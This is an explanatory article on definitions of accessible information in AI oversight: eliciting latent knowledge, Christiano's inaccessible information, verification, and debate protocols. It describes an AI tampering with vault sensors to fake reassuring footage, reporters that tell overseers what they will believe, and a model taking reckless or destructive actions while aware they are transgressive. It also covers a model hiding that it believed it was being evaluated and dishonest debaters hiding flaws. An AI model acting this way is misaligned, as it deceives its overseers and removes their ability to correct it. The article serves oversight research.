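# Proposed definitions of accessible information in machine learning oversight

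## Why "accessible" needs a definition

In machine learning oversight, accessible information is information that the people responsible for a model can get out of it. The idea is needed because a trained model may hold or use facts that nobody explicitly taught it, that do not show in its output, and that its developers do not know how to ask for. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the same fact can be accessible under one but not another. Whether a fact counts as accessible also depends on the skill, computing power and tools of whoever is asking.

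An overseer is the person, team or system that judges a model's outputs and supplies the signal it learns from. Scalable oversight, the research field that studies the overseer's difficulties, has two definitions in circulation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues framed it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supply reliable labels, rewards or critiques that stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The 2016 definition concerns scarce attention, while the 2022 definition concerns overseers who are outmatched. A fact can therefore be inaccessible because nobody has time to check it or because nobody could check it even given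 a year.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no frontier developer has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. But developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) warns that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. The overseer is therefore sometimes an AI system, which may hold information that its operators cannot access.

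### Training signals, labels and hidden states

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic that depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A number called the training signal measures the mistake. If a network with weights $\theta$ produces the output $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$, and the correct answer is $y$, the signal is some measure of error $L(f_\theta(x), y)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this error small on average.

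The $y$ in that formula is called a label when somebody has to supply it, such as a radiologist's diagnosis attached to a scan. Other signals don't need a label, because a person may rate the output or a program may check it, as with a sum or a piece of code. In every case the overseer, or a system the overseer has set up, must be able to compute the signal. A fact that doesn't affect the input, the label or the rating doesn't affect $L$ either. Two networks with identical outputs on the training data therefore get identical scores, even if one would later give false answers about that fact. Such a fact is usually called a latent variable, meaning something about the world that the party asking the question cannot observe directly.

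Much training needs no human labels because the data already contains $y$. For example, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and a video model predicts the next frame. What comes next often depends on latent variables, so a network that tracks them can predict better than one that does not. Researchers look for this tracking in the network's hidden states (also called activations), the numbers it computes between input and output.

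The standard demonstration uses the board game Othello. *From Tokens to States* (2026) recounts how researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, and its hidden states came to encode the full board, which a simple linear formula recovers with over 99% accuracy. Encoding the board helps the network predict moves because the board determines which moves are legal. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists similar findings for chess, and for space and time in large language models, but cautions that tasks this complex make it hard to tell which statistical regularities produce the representation.

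*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether a linear formula can recover the positions of objects from the hidden states of two networks that predict the frames of Atari games. In Breakout, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position for one network and 81% for the other. A linear formula applied to raw pixels, or to an untrained network, did worse than always guessing the average. The paddle's position could be recovered almost perfectly from the hidden states, but also from raw pixels, so only the ball result is much evidence of what the networks learned. Zhang also shifted one network's hidden states in the direction that encodes the ball, and larger shifts changed the predictions more. This is some evidence that the network uses the information, though larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more.

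In both examples, the fact is in the input or follows from it, since the ball is on the screen and the Othello board follows by rule from the moves. Overseers worry more about things that are out of sight, where the evidence is mixed. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the features of masked-out parts of a clip. They rendered scenes in which a moving ball enters a hidden region, with one version where the ball is still there and one where it is gone, and measured which version the model's prediction resembled more. For one size of the model, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment of hiding, and in none of them about a quarter of a second later.

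After a box closed over the ball, a probe (a deliberately limited classifier trained to read a property from hidden states) could still find the ball in the model's encoding of the video for 3.5 seconds. When applied to the predictor's output, the encoder's probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. After three thousand more training steps on synthetic scenes with containers, the prediction kept the ball every time. So a model trained only to predict may or may not learn to track objects hidden from view. Xie and Alanwar found that the outcome depends on the training clips and on which parts of them the training hides.

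### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the overseer's problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and many other sensors and actuators. These work together in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so the owner trains an AI system to operate them.

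The system uses a predictor that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

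Nothing in this loop refers to the diamond itself. Suppose one plan bolts a door before the thief arrives, while another lets the thief in and feeds the camera a picture of a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted footage is the same, so the human judgment is the same, and the search has no ground for preferring the bolted door. Christiano and colleagues give a version with numbers. For some set of situations, let the vault have a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond then appears safe about 2% of the time, and in roughly half of those cases it is gone. (They grant that 1% would be far too high for tampering by random actions. A search for good-looking footage, however, is not random.)

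The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there, which is a latent variable for the owner but may be something else for the predictor. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering, the calculation behind the forecast must somehow take the tampering into account. This argument depends on an accurate forecast, and real video predictors can fail: V-JEPA 2 can lose track of an object within a third of a second. If the predictor is accurate, the answer to the owner's question is somewhere inside it. More cameras would help, but ARC did not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them too.

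### What depends on the definition

Whether a fact is accessible determines what the owner can train on. When a weak AI runs the vault and its plans are simple, people can watch the video, follow the actions and say with confidence whether the diamond is in place. Their answers are producible labels, meaning correct answers that the overseer can supply for training with the skill, budget and tools available. When the AI's plans are too complex to follow, Christiano and colleagues note, the same people would often answer wrongly. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so its accessibility depends on the situation in which it is asked.

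The definition also determines which answers the owner should trust. The owner could train a reporter, the component that answers questions, on simple cases and then question it about hard ones. The reporter might state the predictor's own estimate, or it might give whatever answer a human evaluator would believe, and the two behaviours look alike on the simple cases. An owner who counts the diamond's location as accessible because the system can give an answer will act on that answer, while one who requires some assurance that the reporter is honest won't act on it without that assurance.

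The phrase "the model knew" has moved from thought experiments into developers' own documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which a Claude model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". The method trains one network to turn a hidden state into a text description and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers corroborated their case studies with independent methods.

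Claims like these can mean quite different things. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a strict definition for factual questions. A model has hidden knowledge if a scoring method with access to its intermediate computations shows more knowledge of the facts, by a clear margin, than every method restricted to its output probabilities. This definition compares two routes to the answer and does not require the model to have used the fact for anything. Christiano and colleagues ask for more in one respect, because one of their informal signs of knowledge is a feature of the computation that robustly correlates with the fact and improves the model's performance because of that correlation. They "don't pretend to have a formal definition" and leave the final decision to human judgment.

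Evidence that models hold more information than they express is easy to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work in which hidden states predict whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. But this evidence doesn't establish what an overseer could have done with that information. After an accident, "the model knew" sounds like an accusation that somebody failed to ask. Whether the accusation is fair depends on whether the fact was accessible to that overseer at the time. A readout that researchers built six months later doesn't show that it was.

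### Four questions for any definition

Every definition of accessible information has to specify who can access it. Bowman and colleagues faced this problem when they hired five people per task to answer hard questions with an AI assistant's help. In each group, one person did so much better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on questions about long stories) that the researchers excluded that person from the results. They wanted participants who lacked something the model could provide, and these two didn't. Defining the information as "accessible to humans" would not have distinguished these two from the other participants.

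Whether information is accessible depends as much on how an overseer looks for it as on who the overseer is. An overseer can check a claim against the world, question the model, train it on labels, or read its hidden states, and these methods do not reach the same facts. For example, a probe on the video encoding could detect the ball in the closed box, but the model's prediction almost never showed it. The literature uses "accessible" loosely. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) calls information accessible when a probe can reveal it, and adds that a probe does not confirm that the model uses the information. A safety team would be wrong to take "accessible" there to mean that the model will output the information if asked.

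Whether information is accessible also depends on the overseer's time, money, computation and assistance. The long stories in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the participants had five. Almost any careful reader could have found the answers in half an hour, but in five minutes they were largely accessible only through the assistant. The overseer's ability relative to the model's matters too, and how much it matters depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled weaker systems overseeing stronger ones across a fixed gap in general ability of 400 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate and 9.4% of the time in a war game.

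The easiest question to overlook is whether the overseer must be able to tell that the answer is right. Suppose the SmartVault correctly reports that the diamond is in place. The owner has received a true answer but cannot distinguish it from the answer a deceptive or mistaken system would have given. Some hold that the information is accessible because it has reached the owner, while others hold that the owner must also be able to tell that it is true. Much of the disagreement between the definitions below comes from this choice.

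- The earliest definition, from 2020, counts a fact as accessible if the overseer can check it, or if a model trained on checkable facts also comes to report it correctly.
- A verification standard admits only those facts whose truth the overseer can establish, using whatever evidence and help are available.
- Under a training standard, a fact is accessible if producible labels are enough to train a reporter that states the model's own estimate of it.
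- Amplification extends the overseer, so that a fact is accessible if a person could work it out with many assistants answering subquestions.
- Usable information is a quantity and not a yes-or-no verdict: how much better an observer limited to certain prediction rules can predict one variable after seeing another.
- For researchers who work with probes, a fact is accessible if a deliberately restricted classifier can read it from the hidden states.
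- A representation standard requires that some feature of the model's computation track the fact, and excludes facts that one could merely calculate from what the model holds.

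## The first definition: direct checks and transfer

Paul Christiano gave the earliest of these definitions in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). His example is a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. Anybody can check the predictions by listening to her. Because thoughts help to explain speech, the model may also contain a detailed representation of her thoughts and still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano calls the answer inaccessible information.

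A fact can become accessible through two mechanisms:

- **Direct checking:** if the overseer can check X, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, then X is accessible.
- **Transfer:** if the simplest model that outputs some accessible information X also outputs Y, then Y is accessible.

Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms, and everything else is inaccessible. A set is closed if applying either mechanism to its members never produces anything outside it. The definition requires the smallest such set because the set of all facts is also closed. The smallest closed set contains only what an overseer can reach from nothing by a chain of checks and transfers. Christiano presents this definition as informal and says he is ignoring many nuances.

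### Building the set from Alice's words

The first definition builds a set of accessible facts, starting from an empty set. The overseer can find out what Alice will say next by waiting for her to say it, so that fact is added. A check can also use the results of earlier checks. Once Alice's remarks from Monday and Thursday are both in the set, the overseer can compare them, so whether she contradicts herself is added too.

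The overseer can also check some conditional facts by experiment. If the overseer decides at random whether to offer Alice a discount, and does this many times, the results show roughly what she would say in either case. Christiano notes that such a check is only probabilistic and can't cover conditions nobody can create. For example, no experiment will show what Alice would have said today had she grown up in another country.

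The next step is to train a model on all the information accessible so far. If the simplest model that predicts Alice's next day also correctly predicts her next month, then her next month is accessible by transfer, although nobody has checked it. The same model might even be right about the other childhood. Facts that become accessible by transfer can support further checks, and the set of accessible facts is complete when another round of checks and transfer adds nothing.

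What Alice is thinking is not accessible under this definition. The overseer can't check it directly and can only ask what she would say under different conditions, which yields more facts about her speech. Transfer also fails. The simplest model that predicts her speech may well contain a good representation of her thoughts, and so have done nearly all the work needed to answer the question. But the model outputs the words Alice will say, and turning its internal workings into a description of her thoughts that a person could understand takes extra machinery, which Christiano calls the "last mile".

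He writes $M$ for the model that reports only accessible facts and $M^*$ for a related model that uses all of $M$'s machinery to explain what is going on in Alice's head. If simplicity means a short description, the lengths are related roughly by

$$\text{length}(M^*) = \text{length}(M) + t, \qquad t > 0,$$

where $t$ is the length of the last mile. Since $M$ already outputs every accessible fact and is shorter, $M^*$ is never the simplest model that does so. The size of $t$ makes no difference to the verdict. A thought that ten more lines of code would put into words is just as inaccessible, on this definition, as one that would take a million. The Othello network has a very short last mile, a linear formula from its hidden states to the board. The board is accessible anyway, but only because anybody can work it out from the moves.

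To obtain $M^*$, the overseer needs a training objective on which $M$ does worse. Christiano thinks this part is easy, because $M$ won't spontaneously produce a coherent story about Alice's thoughts. But such an objective may equally favour a model that gives whatever answer will please the trainer. One commenter on the post proposed training the final step on invented cases, by making up hidden facts, generating observations from them, and training a translator to recover the facts from $M$'s output. The overseer knows the right answers in the invented cases, but for the real Alice it would again be relying on transfer that nobody could check.

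### Christiano's pairs

Christiano offers ten pairs of questions as candidates for the two sides of the line.

| Probably accessible | Possibly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a financial statement shows | How much money its owner really has |
| Whether somebody is coughing | What is happening in their immune system |
| How senators will vote | How alliances in the senate stand |
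| What appears on a computer screen | Whether an intruder controls the computer |
| The market price of a company | The real value of its intellectual property |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to see |
| What the news shows from 5,000 miles away | What is going on there |
| Whether an argument convinces people | Whether the argument is correct |
| What will happen tomorrow | What will happen in a year |

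In most rows, the fact on the left is something the overseer will observe, and the fact on the right helps to cause or explain it. The bank balance belongs on the right, even though most people would say they can check it, because Christiano argues that they can check only what the statement shows. They care about who controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money, and somebody able to falsify the statement could interfere with that too. Whether the damaged machine part can be checked depends on the overseer, since a mechanic may be allowed to take the machine apart when an operator is not. The last row differs from the others because the only difficulty is that next year comes too late, and the overseer will be able to see it as easily as tomorrow when it arrives.

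Christiano makes this distinction because he expects inaccessible facts to matter in competition. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, comparing two options on some number it can easily measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as the maintainability of its code and the goodwill of its customers. People who can ask their AI systems only about accessible quantities would be in a similar position, and could lose to AI systems that also use inaccessible information when they plan. People are also at a disadvantage because they need one particular quantity to be accessible, how well things are really going for them, while a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal to be accessible, and almost any goal would do.

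### A version with functions and encodings

A commenter questioned the transfer mechanism, asking why the simplest model's output should count as accessible when it might be false about matters nobody can check. Christiano replied that he had meant correct output. If a model transfers to outputting that Neptune weighs 100 kg, that doesn't make Neptune's weight accessible. The model has to transfer to reporting the weight correctly, or at least to giving answers that are real evidence about it, or perhaps the overseer must also have access to that evidence. He added that this shows why it is hard to be formal, then offered a version he called "more formal but less correct".

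Treat each question as a function $f$ from possible worlds to answers. "How heavy is Neptune?" assigns to each possible world the weight of Neptune in that world. Write $w_0$ for the real world and $A$ for the set of accessible functions. A function $f^*$ belongs to $A$ if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The overseer can check a claimed value of $f^*(w_0)$, using oracles (black boxes that always answer correctly) for other functions in $A$.
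2. There are an encoding $R$ of functions and a value $r^*$ such that, if $g$ is the simplest function with $g(R(f)) = f(w_0)$ for every $f$ in $A$, then $g(r^*) = f^*(w_0)$.

In machine learning terms, $R$ turns questions into inputs, $g$ is the trained model, and $r^*$ is the input that gets the new answer from the model.

Read literally, the second condition admits far too much. Suppose Alice is angry and will speak today. The model correctly answers "yes" to the accessible question "Will Alice speak today?", and "yes" is also the right answer to "Is Alice angry?" So the overseer can use the encoding of the question about speaking as $r^*$, and the condition holds. Every yes-or-no fact satisfies the condition in this way if some accessible question has the same answer. A repair would have to specify $r^*$ without reference to the answer, for example by requiring one scheme of inputs that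 works across many questions or many worlds.

The word "every" causes a subtler problem. In the informal definition, the simplest model has to output *some* accessible information, whereas here $g$ has to fit *all* of it. Adding a function to $A$ can change which $g$ is simplest, and the new $g$ may make errors that the old one didn't. A fact could then qualify at one stage of the construction but not at the next, so a smallest closed set is not guaranteed to exist.

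The notation also assumes that $f^*(w_0)$ is a definite answer. Another commenter doubted this for Alice, and distinguished information that is hard to get from questions with no unique answer. There may be no single thing she is "really" thinking, in which case a better method of access would not find one.

### Checkable by whom, simplest by what measure

Christiano concedes that checking is a matter of degree, but he uses a simple threshold under which information is accessible if anyone can test it even once during training. This is easy to meet, because if a manufacturer can afford to saw open one turbine blade, hidden damage in that blade counts as accessible, though one label is very little to train a model on. The threshold also leaves out how long the check takes, how much it costs, and how often it gives the wrong result. What counts as accessible depends on the length of training,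 since a thirteen-month run would leave time to check a forecast for the coming year.

"Simplest" is harder to define. The usual formal measure is the length of the shortest program that computes something, which depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a large model but may well exceed the length of the last mile. In a language with a built-in instruction for describing thoughts, $M^*$ might be the shorter program, and Alice's thoughts would become accessible. Christiano also distinguishes the simplest model from the one that takes the least compute to run, and the two can give different answers.

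In practice, training finds some network that fits the data rather than searching for the shortest program that does, and how the two are related is an empirical question. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a thought experiment that later researchers have come close to running. Suppose people had invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, and trained a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. Flint presumes that an accurate network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to make the predictions. A commenter objected that people had predicted positions in the sky since ancient times with models that did not contain Newton's laws.

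The commenter was closer to the truth, at least for the networks that researchers have tried. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets. It predicted trajectories with near-perfect precision, but they found that its extrapolations depended only weakly on the quantities that determine motion in Newtonian mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces didn't emerge in that network's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

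This makes the transfer mechanism less useful to an overseer, but it doesn't refute Christiano's definition, which refers to the simplest model and not the model that training finds. Newton's laws may follow from the simplest model of the planets, but an overseer who trains a network on planetary positions may get a model from which the laws don't follow.

### Forecasts a year ahead

For the last of his pairs, Christiano says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. If the simplest model for predicting the next day were a fully accurate physical simulation, running it for longer might give long-term predictions too, but he calls this transfer "kind of dicey".

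Weather and climate models provide a test of transfer, since researchers train them on short steps and then run them for years by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Temporal horizons in forecasting* that solutions found by training on short horizons give worse long-term predictions, while solutions found on long horizons also do well in the short term. However, training becomes harder as the horizon grows. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that predictions often blow up or become unrealistically blurry over many steps.

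Some models do far better. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) trained generative models to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead and ran them for up to ten years, or about 14,600 steps. The best kind stayed close to the real long-run averages of the weather. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) reports that 22 of 37 simulations with a different model, NeuralGCM, stayed stable for forty years, though those runs received sea-surface temperatures and sea ice as external inputs.

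So "What will happen in a year?" is too coarse a question. Average rainfall over a decade may be accessible by transfer from six-hour forecasts, but these results give no reason to think that the weather on a particular afternoon next June is. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* also reports that earlier work found no correlation between a model's error on medium-range forecasts and its long-run bias, so an overseer who can check only the medium range would learn little about which model to trust for the long run. The climate researchers could tell which models had transferred well because they had long-run climate data to compare them with, but the overseer in Christiano's undecided case has nothing to compare with.

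### Correct answers that nobody can recognise

The commenter who had prompted the Neptune example accepted Christiano's clarification, then argued that an overseer who can't tell whether the model transferred correctly has to treat every answer that relies on transfer as suspect. This makes even a correct transfer "inaccessible in some sense". The SmartVault's owner has the same difficulty with a true report.

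Christiano had partly anticipated this. His last qualification about Neptune was that the evidence should itself be accessible, which comes close to requiring that the overseer can tell whether the answer is right. But the semi-formal version omits this and requires only that $g(r^*)$ equal the true answer. Under that version, two overseers could receive the same report about Neptune from equally opaque models, and Neptune's weight would be accessible only to the one whose model happened to be right.

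The commenter's objection seems right for somebody deciding whether to act on an answer. Christiano's definition, which doesn't require anyone to be able to recognise a correct answer, makes more sense for the other half of his argument, the danger from AI systems that pursue long-term goals. He suggests that a model trained to predict total reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to total reward over the next 50 years. If that generalisation was correct, a system that planned on that basis could gain influence even if no person could confirm it. The commenter similarly argued that if many actors rely on transfer and hope for the best, those whose values happen to transfer correctly will have the advantage.

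### Training protocols, search and design

A later review of Christiano's post restated the definition in terms of training. Information inside an AI system is accessible if there is a straightforward way to set up a training protocol that gives the system an incentive to communicate the information reliably and accurately. This version drops the closure, the simplest model and the chain of checks. $M^*$ is no longer ruled out for being longer than $M$, since a suitable protocol might still produce it. A lucky transfer no longer counts, because nothing makes it reliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also treats the problem as one of training, but defines honesty as accurately reporting one's *beliefs*. A model that reports its mistaken estimate of Neptune's weight could meet this standard but fail Christiano's.

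Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter, used an example closer to the original, in which a model learns to predict a day ahead and successfully transfers to predicting a month ahead. He found the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thinks about alignment in terms of what a human would say after thinking for a long time, and he pointed out that this also relies on transfer, from short stretches of human reasoning to long ones. Christiano expected that amplifying human reasoning would eventually fail to produce some inaccessible facts.

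Flint takes Christiano's argument as a general case against choosing models by their behaviour alone. In machine learning, people define a large space of possible models and a procedure that scores each one by its behaviour, then search for a model that scores well. Flint compares this to a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of all shapes and another grades them, sending back only a score. The method works when a good solution is easier to recognise than to design. It can't reliably select for honesty about inaccessible facts, because an honest answer and a merely plausible one can get the same score. Flint recommends looking inside the model and relying more on design, as engineers do with aeroplanes and microwave ovens.

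Christiano answered in the comments that design was being "badly outperformed by search" in AI, and that telling people to design a system is not much different from telling them to find some way to build one. He was more hopeful about a future in which AI systems do the designing, but thought it better to prepare for the case in which search wins. Another commenter, who works on a hand-written, fully legible learning algorithm, said that inaccessible information remains a very hard problem there too. Once such a system reads a book, it becomes a new system whose contents nobody wrote. Flint replied that design has to be part of how people build the basic architecture, which will probably still use search to make sense of what it observes. This does not resolve the commenter's difficulty, because an overseer would want to ask about what the system learned from the book.

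It is unclear how Christiano's definition treats looking inside the model. The overseer can read every weight, so the weights are accessible by direct checking. If some method let the overseer confirm from the weights that the model represents Alice as angry, that fact about the model would be accessible in the same way. Alice's actual mood would then be accessible to the extent that the model is right about her. Christiano wrote in 2020 that he knew of no concrete proposal for understanding a model well enough to tell an honest answer from one chosen to please, but that he had no clear sense of the obstacles either.

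## What an overseer can verify

A verification standard uses the checking part of Christiano's 2020 definition without the transfer part. A fact is accessible under this standard if the overseer can confirm that a claimed answer is right. A true report from the SmartVault therefore doesn't make the diamond's location accessible unless the owner can confirm it.

A checking procedure can fail by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call a review $(\delta, \gamma)$-certified if the probability of accepting a false claim is guaranteed to be at most $\delta$, whatever the model says to support it, and the probability of accepting a true claim from an honest model is guaranteed to be at least $1 - \gamma$. Both bounds are needed because a reviewer could meet the first by rejecting every claim and the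 second by accepting every claim.

### Observation and instruments

The simplest check is for the overseer to look directly or work out the answer unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare this to the complexity class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). If $H$ is the overseer's procedure and $q$ is the question, the overseer computes the answer $H(q)$ without the model's help.

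What an overseer can observe depends on instruments. Neptune is too faint for the naked eye, and astronomers first inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Friedl and colleagues describe the planet as a latent variable for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Before then, a colleague who checked the calculations and found no mistake would have confirmed only that a planet in that position would explain the orbit of Uranus. The telescope let astronomers check for the planet itself, and the check took little effort because Galle knew from the calculation where to look.

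Better instruments don't help an overseer who can't interpret their output. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The drone's AI receives the same data, but the operator can't interpret the laser points, so the AI may be able to estimate the size and shape of nearby objects much more accurately.

### Certificates

An overseer who can't find an answer may still be able to check one. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that a formula comes out true. Take

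$$(a \lor \neg b) \land (b \lor c) \land (\neg a \lor \neg c),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". Three variables allow only eight settings, so anybody could try them all. A formula with 300 variables allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and no known method is quick on every formula.

Now let a model propose that $a$ and $b$ are true and $c$ is false. The overseer goes through the brackets one by one and finds something true in each: $a$ in the first, $b$ in the second, $\neg c$ in the third. A formula with a thousand brackets would need a thousand checks of this kind, which is tedious but feasible. The proposed setting is a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. The class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" always has a certificate $x$ that a polynomial-time procedure can check, so that the answer is "yes" exactly when

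$$\exists x \; H(q, x) = 1.$$

The overseer doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the certificate or know how they found it, because no one, however capable, can produce a valid certificate for a formula that has no solution.

It is much harder to confirm that a formula has *no* solution than that it has one. There is no setting of the variables to show, and most complexity theorists expect that some formulas without solutions have no short proof of that fact. The same question can therefore be accessible if the answer is "yes" but not if it is "no". This matters for oversight because many safety claims are negative. A single example of a plan going wrong can show that the plan is dangerous, but there may be no comparably short proof that it never goes wrong.

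### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for claims that are too hard to check directly. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave more true and useful information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, in which each side has picked its best reply, rather than every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

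If each side makes one statement, Alice can win exactly when

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, when she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. More rounds add more alternations of "there exists" and "for all". Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many rounds, a polynomial-time judge and optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes the claim that a formula has no solution, which Bob could refute by producing one.

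A judge can settle a debate over a count of primes by checking some additions and testing one number. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she truthfully says four below 8, she must say three from 8 to 15 to reach seven, and Bob points to that half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second part. Next she claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob points to the last pair, Alice has to name 14 or 15, and the judge finds that the number she names isn't prime. Directly counting the primes among all numbers of up to 300 binary digits would be infeasible, but a debate would need only about 300 rounds of addition and one test.

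Bob can point to the false half because he can count the primes himself. The theorem allows both debaters unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. They hope that in practice lying is harder than refuting a lie, but say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

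The agents in that experiment could choose which pixels to reveal, but they couldn't falsify them. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal cannot be a lie, and that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown. This is a serious problem for the SmartVault, because if a plan controls everything the camera shows, two debaters can never produce evidence about the diamond that the owner can check.

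*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computation. It models a task as a long computation that sometimes asks for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract means what it should. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with polynomial work even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is constant, so a rater would see the same number of sentences for a contract of ten pages or a thousand. For a computation of $T$ steps that uses $S$ units of memory, the honest debater's work is of order $T \log T$ and the verifier's $S \log T$.

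Classical results about checking a single powerful prover apply to problems with exact mathematical definitions, and the main ones fail when the computation may consult a black box such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make efficient checking possible again by having two provers compete in a debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented efficient single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, so a second debater isn't always necessary.

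The main limitation is that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge step by step with enough care. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reasoning written this way can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim the judge can decide. But a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument by choosing subclaims so that one is false and neither side can tell which.

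Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a number $x$ that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that $x$ isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that $x$ is prime anyway. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor of $x$. Bob knows that she must be wrong about at least one range, but to say which one he would have to find a factor, which is impractical if $x$ is large enough. (A judge could simply run the quick test here. The example stands for cases in which the debaters can't put their real reason for being sure before the judge.)

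If Bob guesses, he will usually pick a subclaim that is true. If the argument has a single flaw and each of $d$ rounds has $q$ subclaims, random choices lead him to the flaw about once in $q^d$ debates, or once in a million for ten subclaims and six rounds. The judge can't side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long and correct argument. The problem also arose unplanned in earlier experiments where people debated physics questions.

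In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. Each round compares Bob's new estimates with his previous one, and the last round compares his estimate with a human judgement.

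Alice gains very little from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can locate. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can say which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most about 0.01.

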